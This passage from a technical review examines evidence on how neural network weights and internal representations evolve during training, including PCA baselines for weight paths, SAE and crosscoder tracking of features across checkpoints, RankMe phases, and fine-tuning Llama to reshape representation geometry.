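Xu's models need three to five components, while a random walk needs six. The gap is smaller if the walk has a slight drift. Suppose that between snapshots the weights take a random step of length 1 and also move 0.2 in one fixed direction. Xu would have saved about 50 snapshots by the time the loss converged at around step 5,000. Over 50 snapshots, the drift contributes half of the total variance, because it keeps adding up while the random steps partly cancel.

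| Components | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, random walk | 61% | 76% | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| Variance explained, walk with slight drift | 80% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

With this drift, three components are enough. A network's weights have to drift towards useful values for it to learn, so a random walk with drift is a fairer baseline than one without. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the weights of ResNet-50, a large image classifier, and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with a large drift.

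Shorter sequences of snapshots need even fewer components. Xu reports that the weights collapse onto the manifold within the first 20–30% of training. The first fifth of a 5,000-step run contains only ten snapshots, and a driftless random walk with ten snapshots needs five components to explain 90% of the variance.

Plots of the training path can also mislead. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that a random walk plotted on its principal components traces Lissajous curves. A turning point in such a plot may therefore come from PCA rather than from a change in what the network is learning.

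### Comparing the path with a baseline

*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds* has no baseline of this kind for the number of components. Xu added one in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). The models had two layers, with MLPs, and were trained on six operations modulo 97, of which they grokked four. One component explained 68–83% of the variance in the attention weights' path, 5 to 20 standard deviations more than it would for a random walk.

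This rules out a pure random walk, but the large number of standard deviations makes the difference look bigger than it is. Random walks in high dimensions all produce values very close to 61%, so even a small departure is many standard deviations. A walk in which drift contributes between about 20% and 60% of the variance would produce the whole range from 68% to 83%.

Part of the drift may come from weight decay. At Xu's settings, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. By step 2,900, when the models grok addition, this alone would have shrunk the initial weights by about 94%, moving them in a straight line towards zero whatever the network had learned. Models without weight decay also had a fairly high first component, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) gives some support for its role, reporting that the leading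 direction of recent updates reflects learning before a network groks and compression by weight decay afterwards.

The follow-up also leaves the effect of MLP layers unclear. In the earlier study, MLP layers destroyed the low-dimensional structure, but in the follow-up, the attention weights of models with MLP layers follow a nearly one-dimensional path. The studies used different tasks and optimisers, and only the follow-up reports using weight decay. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

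The concentration doesn't behave the same way on other tasks either. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studied a bracket-matching task called Dyck and SCAN, a test of whether models can follow new combinations of familiar commands. On Dyck, the first component's share started falling before the model grokked and went from about 87% to 52%, less than a random walk would give. On SCAN, it kept rising as the model grokked and afterwards.

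The size of the update-order effect is a more consistent signal. In all 12 modular arithmetic runs that grokked, it began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, and it also grew before the models generalised on Dyck and SCAN. Unlike restricted loss, it can be measured without knowing the final algorithm. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two operations that the models never grokked, so an early rise doesn't show that a model is about to generalise.

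### Confining training to the subspace

Xu also intervened in training by shrinking, after step 500, the part of each gradient that lay outside a 16-dimensional subspace built from the principal components. Shrinking that part by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while doing the same with a random subspace made almost no difference. Removing all of that part stopped all 12 runs from grokking, and so did confining them to a random subspace. Xu concludes that grokking depends on specific learned directions.

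The random control is a weak comparison because a random subspace contains almost none of the gradient, so this version shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides gradients by their recent size, which largely undoes this shrinking. The complete removal is also hard to interpret. All 16 directions lie in the attention matrices, so confining the gradient to them stops the embeddings and MLPs from learning. At most, this result shows that a network can't learn to generalise by moving only within the execution manifold.

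A better control would compare each path with its own random path. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into learned vectors, builds these by shuffling the step lengths from each optimisation path and adding the steps up again in random directions. Smaller models' paths needed 82–89% as many dimensions as their random paths, which means much of their apparent simplicity came from adding up steps. At the largest scale, the models' paths needed more dimensions than the random ones. For Xu's models, the random paths should also include a steady drift and, where the optimiser uses it, weight decay.

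Matching the number of components would not settle the question, since many kinds of path can have the same number. A more decisive test would find the subspace from the first half of training and measure how much of the later movement stays inside it. The later steps of a random walk would fall almost entirely outside that subspace, and adding drift would contribute only one fixed direction inside it. If most of the later movement stayed within the same three or four dimensions, and they captured more of it than they would for a random walk with drift, the low-dimensional path would be a real property of learning.

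The subspace leaves out 10% of the variance, which might contain something the model needs, and existing measurements don show whether it does. To test whether the computation also develops in the subspace, researchers could start from the initial weights and add only the part of the learned change that lies in it. If the resulting model still solved the task, that would be good evidence for the execution manifold.

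### Weight paths and sparse latents

In the first study, Xu also trained SAEs on the models' intermediate activations. Three to five latents, out of several hundred, correlated strongly with features of the task, but setting them to zero barely reduced accuracy. The largest drop came early in training, when the models still performed poorly. Xu concludes that the computation is spread across the execution manifold and that SAEs can't break it into sparse features.

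The execution manifold describes weights and the SAEs describe activations, so evidence for one description isn't evidence against the other. A network whose weights followed a straight line during training could still end up with activations made of sparse directions, circles or some other structure.

Another problem is that the latents Xu removed tracked the number and positions of the markers, while the model's answer is a sum of values. If other latents represented the values or the sum, removing the marker latents would leave those other latents intact. The model could also locate the markers using information spread over many other latents, as in the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues describe. The study also doesn't report how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations. If the reconstruction was poor, the SAEs may have missed the sum because they were badly trained, and the result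 wouldn't be evidence about sparse features in general.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) shows how different weights and activations can be. Xu took the leading directions of recent weight updates, moved the weights slightly along each one, and recorded how much the residual stream changed for every pair of inputs. In models that learned addition, the size of the change varied across inputs mainly as a single wave. For multiplication, the same pattern appeared once the numbers were relabelled so that multiplication became addition. For subtraction, a few waves were needed to describe the change, and no simple set of waves described it for $a^2 + b^2$.

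Yet the changes in activations spread over about 40 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions, so one direction in weight space moved the activations in many directions at once. SAEs and individual attention heads didn't pick out these update directions either, and Xu argues that the simple structure lies in which inputs an update affects. A low-dimensional weight path is therefore even weaker evidence for low-dimensional features.

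*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) follows training through the activations instead. It describes a layer at each checkpoint by how its activations vary together across a fixed set of inputs. Tortuosity is the length of the path through these descriptions divided by the straight distance from start to finish. It was higher when the task required combining more input factors. Among tasks that combined the same number of factors, representations with higher tortuosity changed more when training continued. Tortuosity shows how much a representation was reorganised during training, but it doesn't identify features or distinguish circles from separate directions.

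Testing whether SAEs miss the computation in the marker task would require looking for the model's representation of the sum. The SAE would first have to reconstruct the activations well enough for the model to keep its accuracy. Researchers could then find a small subspace of activations that controls the answer, using the kind of swap that Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, and look for the SAE latents that write to it. If removing the subspace stopped the model from answering correctly, but removing any modest set of latents did not, the SAE would have failed to isolate the sum. If removing a few latents was enough, the sum would have a sparse description, regardless of how the weights had changed during training.

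## Training and fine-tuning of language models

Nanda and colleagues could follow the circles for modular addition through training because they knew which frequencies to look for. Nobody knows what to look for in most of what a language model learns from text, so researchers compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) using measures that don't require knowing the final mechanism. Some measures give one number for a whole layer, while others follow single latents or the shape of one variable's representation.

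The evidence comes mostly from small models because few developers release checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model and none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3.

### The effective rank of a layer

The simplest measure asks how many dimensions a layer's activations fill. PCA gives the share of variance $p_i$ along each component (these shares are the normalised singular values of the covariance matrix). RankMe turns them into one number with the same formula as Sarkar and Deka's causal dimensionality, the exponential of the entropy:

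$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of $0.5 \times 0.693 + 2 \times 0.25 \times 1.386 = 1.040$, so RankMe is $e^{1.040} = 2.83$, compared with 3 for three equal shares.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed RankMe throughout the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia models, mainly from the last token's activations in the last layer. The loss fell almost steadily, but the rank fell, rose and fell again.

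| Phase | RankMe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, as the learning rate rises | Falls quickly | The model repeats itself regardless of context |
| Expansion | Rises, typically two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases in the training data |
| Compression | Falls | The match levels off or weakens slightly, and answers to factual questions improve sharply |

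Li and colleagues measured the match with short phrases using a lookup model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts what came next there. That stretch was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases on the trivia questions they tested. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose during both expansion and compression, so only some abilities follow the phases closely. OLMo 2 7B also showed signs of expanding and compressing again late in training.

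Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a linear toy model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens. Compression occurred only if some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. With a squared-error loss, the rank rose and levelled off. Compression can therefore come from token frequencies and the choice of loss, even in a model too simple to use long-range context. In real models, compression may coincide with better question answering without causing it. Li and colleagues say their evidence is mainly correlational.

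The answers also depend less on the directions with the most variance than on the rest. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten components from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on SciQ barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

Training after pretraining also changes the rank. Li and colleagues tracked it through Tülu 3.1, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The rank rose during training on example responses and rose further during training on pairs of better and worse responses. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. On competition maths problems, the RLVR model solved more than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256.

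Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Suppose one model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance per attempt on 90% of them and no chance on the rest. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the first model scores 70% with any number of attempts, while the second scores about 50% with 16 attempts and 90% with 256. A narrower range of solutions would be consistent with a lower rank, although the evidence comes from one series of models.

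RankMe can't distinguish many sparse directions from a few manifolds. If a layer stores twelve unrelated on-off features, all equally common and each with its own perpendicular direction, RankMe is 12. It is also 12 if the layer stores six independent variables on flat circles of the same size in perpendicular planes, or a single variable on a loop that bends equally through twelve dimensions. The expansion phase could therefore mean that the model is adding features, adding curves or bending the curves it already has. Like PCA, RankMe also can't exceed the number of dimensions in the layer, so it can't reveal superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

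### Latents across checkpoints

Researchers can use SAEs to follow individual features only if they can recognise the same latent at different checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate SAE at each checkpoint and pairs latents that fire on the same inputs. A latent without a partner counts as born or dead. However, SAEs also differ by chance. By this standard, 70% of the latents that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B would count as dead after a second SAE training run, even though the model had not changed. The 2026 study therefore includes a check with new random starting weights.

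Applying a finished model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) to earlier checkpoints doesn't always work. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried a version of this on the matrix that converts Pythia-160M's last activation into scores for the next token. The SAE fitted the final matrix but failed on those from early checkpoints.

Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, initializes each SAE with the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Activations change little between nearby checkpoints, so a latent can keep its place in the dictionary, and the later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

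Xu and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M. For each latent, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most in the fully trained model. At every earlier checkpoint, they measured how similar the activations for those 25 tokens were to one another, compared with those for random tokens. Latents for a single token, such as "century", scored high from the start. This needn't reflect any learning, because a repeated token has the same embedding even in an untrained network. Latents for broader concepts started low, rose gradually and levelled off. One such latent, for user authentication, fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()".

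The latents' directions kept drifting after their meanings had settled. Using directions from one checkpoint to interpret another would therefore give wrong results, even when both models represent the same concept. The continuity between latents might partly come from how SAE-Track initializes each SAE, but Xu and colleagues report that the activations also converge without that initialization.

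### One dictionary for all checkpoints

Crosscoders avoid the matching step. Gurnee and colleagues used one to link layers, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used them to link 32 checkpoints. If $x_t$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$, then

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_t\, x_t + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{(t)} + c_t$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak scores to zero and $c_t$ is a constant vector. Every checkpoint shares the scores $z_i$, but latent $i$ has a separate direction $d_i^{(t)}$ at each one. These directions don't have length one. The sparsity penalty shrinks a latent's direction at any checkpoint where it doesn't help the reconstruction, so the length of $d_i^{(t)}$ measures how strongly the feature is present there.

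Ge and colleagues found two common patterns among features in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features exist in the untrained network, weaken and recover around step 128, and then fade. Most others begin to form around step 1,000 and usually last. A typical one is present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. The maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000 is 66%, because 11 checkpoints come before that step.

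Feature directions before and after step 1,000 are almost orthogonal, and afterwards they rotate more slowly. Ge and colleagues describe this as a turning point for nearly all features. Part of the change may be noise, because a feature that forms at step 1,000 has almost no strength before then, so its earlier direction is poorly determined. Some of the later rotation could also come from the whole activation space rotating, which needn't change what the model computes. Comparing the angles between features across checkpoints would show whether the features move relative to one another.

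Features that respond to the previous token appear mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier work, which found that the induction mechanism depends on previous-token heads. More complex features generally tend to peak later, but the tendency is weak. Among 100 features that a language model rated for complexity, the correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variation.

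Researchers disagree somewhat about how suddenly features form. Xu and colleagues describe a mostly gradual process, Ge and colleagues find both gradual and abrupt cases, and Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report clear thresholds in training time and model size. These findings may be compatible, since a feature that forms gradually still crosses any fixed threshold at a specific training step.

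A long decoder direction shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimate how much setting a latent to zero would weaken a model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the women are". For each latent, they divide the size $|E_c|$ of this effect at checkpoint $c$ by the total over three checkpoints:

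$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|}$$

The study compared Pythia-1B after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 respectively, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Latents that mattered early tended to detect particular words or word endings, and later ones more often detected grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. The model's accuracy had already passed 90% by 4 billion tokens, but the way it did the task kept changing long afterwards.

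The shares don't measure the size of the effects. A latent with effects of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.008 has the same shares as one whose effects are each a thousand times larger. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by examining only the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Using absolute values can also hide the fact that a latent helps early in training and does harm later.

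A crosscoder would probably cover a circle of months with separate latents, as an SAE does, but it could still show the circle forming. If twelve month latents started with unrelated directions and ended up in calendar order, with neighboring months 30 degrees apart, the model would have arranged the months in a ring. Other changes would be harder to see because the checkpoints share one set of scores. If a model treated June and July alike at first and later learned to separate them, the crosscoder might show one feature disappearing and two new ones forming.

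### A map of cities

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tracks how a shape known in advance forms in transformers. The data describe 5,075 real cities through seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by several. Each training example, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", identifies the cities only by codes and gives the answer, without any coordinates.

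On the angle task, the city representations start out random. The loss then plateaus for a while, and nearby cities begin to cluster. As the loss drops, the clusters spread into a map. A linear probe for the coordinates improves slightly before the model's accuracy does, much as Nanda and colleagues' progress measures changed before grokking. The map is essentially fixed after the first 15% or so of training, but the loss keeps falling, so the model must be getting better at using the map.

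The training task determines the shape of a model's internal representation of cities. Training only on distances produces threads, angles produce a two-dimensional sheet, compass directions produce separate fragments, and a task called "inside" produces a diffuse cloud. A linear probe can recover the cities' coordinates in most of these cases, so its output would not show these differences in shape.

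Karkada and colleagues explained why models represent months in a circle by how often words occur together. That doesn't seem to explain the shape for these cities, because the questions combine them at random, so the shape has to come from the answers the model must give.

Training on several tasks makes the shapes in different models more alike. Park compared models with CKA, a score that reaches 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities between cities, up to rotation and uniform rescaling. Pairs of models trained on two or three tasks scored about 0.85 in the later layers tested, even when they had no tasks in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, PCA showed a recognisable world map without a probe. If this carries over to language models, variables used in many tasks should have cleaner shapes than those used in only one.

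Park also tested whether the seven-task model could add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to its map. After fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the new cities for distance questions but not for the other tasks. After fine-tuning on angles, it improved on all the tasks. A model with a clean map shared across tasks can therefore learn facts about a new city without placing it properly on that map. Fine-tuning on several tasks at once didn't always help, because some tasks, including distance, interfered with placing the new cities.

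### How training moves concept regions

Most concepts have no coordinates to check a representation against. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, instead follow the region that a concept's examples occupy. They average the directions of the examples to get an axis $a$, then enclose all the examples in a capsule:

$$1 - \cos(x, a) \le s, \qquad n_{\text{low}} \le \lVert x \rVert \le n_{\text{high}}$$

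The span $s$ measures how far the examples spread around the axis, and the other two numbers limit their length. Comparing capsules between checkpoints shows whether a concept has rotated, spread out or changed in strength.

Each kind of training changed the models' concepts differently. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, pretraining rotated concepts at every layer examined, and the final layer's average span shrank from 0.61 to 0.28. When Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL to answer questions about images, almost all the rotation happened in the last layer, and it was only about 13 degrees. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 51.2% to 53.6% but left most of its concepts nearly unchanged. The clearest exception was "minute" as a unit of time, whose span in a late layer shrank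 from 0.71 to 0.59.

One unusual sentence can change the result for "minute", because the span depends on the single example furthest from the axis. The result is also the most striking among 18 concepts at five layers. For images, the capsules hardly isolate the concepts. They contain 94% of new examples on average, but when Tang and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, only 50% to 55% of the images inside a capsule had it.

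A capsule is no better than RankMe at distinguishing directions from curves. If the twelve months have perpendicular directions, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{12} = 0.29$ with their average direction, which gives a span of 0.71. A ring of months around an axis can have the same span. Tang and colleagues also plot how many examples lie within each distance of the axis, but this doesn't distinguish the two arrangements either, because all twelve months are equally far from the axis in both.

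### Training on the geometry itself

The studies so far record what happens to representations as models learn a task. Todd and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to give its representations a chosen shape, then checked whether its answers improved. One of their tasks was the month arithmetic that Llama does with its base-10 adder.

They asked the original model about jumps of up to 95 months, and it got 36.3% right. They then trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, on correct answers to questions with sums up to 24. Accuracy over the full range rose to 71.9%, with most of the gain on sums up to 36. The circles for the sum at layer 18 also became sharper. For periods that fit base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10, the $R^2$ between the activations and an ideal circle rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods.

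For the second LoRA, Todd and colleagues never scored the model's answers. They took the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and for the number to add, and trained the model to place each value at its ideal angle. For each circle, the loss was

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_v \frac{\lVert \hat{\mu}_v - \mu_v \rVert^2}{r_0^2} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - \tau\right)^2$$

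The first term moves $\hat{\mu}_v$, the average activation for value $v$, towards its target $\mu_v$. Here $V$ is the number of values, and $r_0$ is how far the averages originally lay from their centre. The second term moves the ratio $\sigma/\sigma_0$ towards $\tau$, where $\sigma$ is the scatter of individual prompts around their averages and $\sigma_0$ is the original scatter. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms.

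This LoRA reached 73.3%, slightly better than the one trained on answers. None of the circles has a period of 12, and the loss doesn't encode the fact that months repeat, so the result supports the explanation that Llama adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month.

The sharper circles themselves may not have produced the right answers. When Todd and colleagues copied the fine-tuned activations in those eight planes into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the activations along the 16 directions where the two models differed most reproduced most of the gain from fine-tuning. As with line breaking, the training must also have changed something outside its target. Llama often fails when it later converts the sum to a month, and cleaner inputs to the adder wouldn't be enough to fix that.

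The line-breaking experiment also shows that a representation closer to the ideal shape does not necessarily give better performance. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the original model's character-count representation, 73% after training on the task and 93% after training on the shape. But the model trained on the task made smaller errors than the one trained on the shape, especially when it had seen only a few earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, the difference was about 0.4 characters.

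Training with a loss that places the months and numbers on the same circles, but in scrambled order, would help explain the gain in accuracy. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement wouldn't depend on the order that makes rotation useful for addition.
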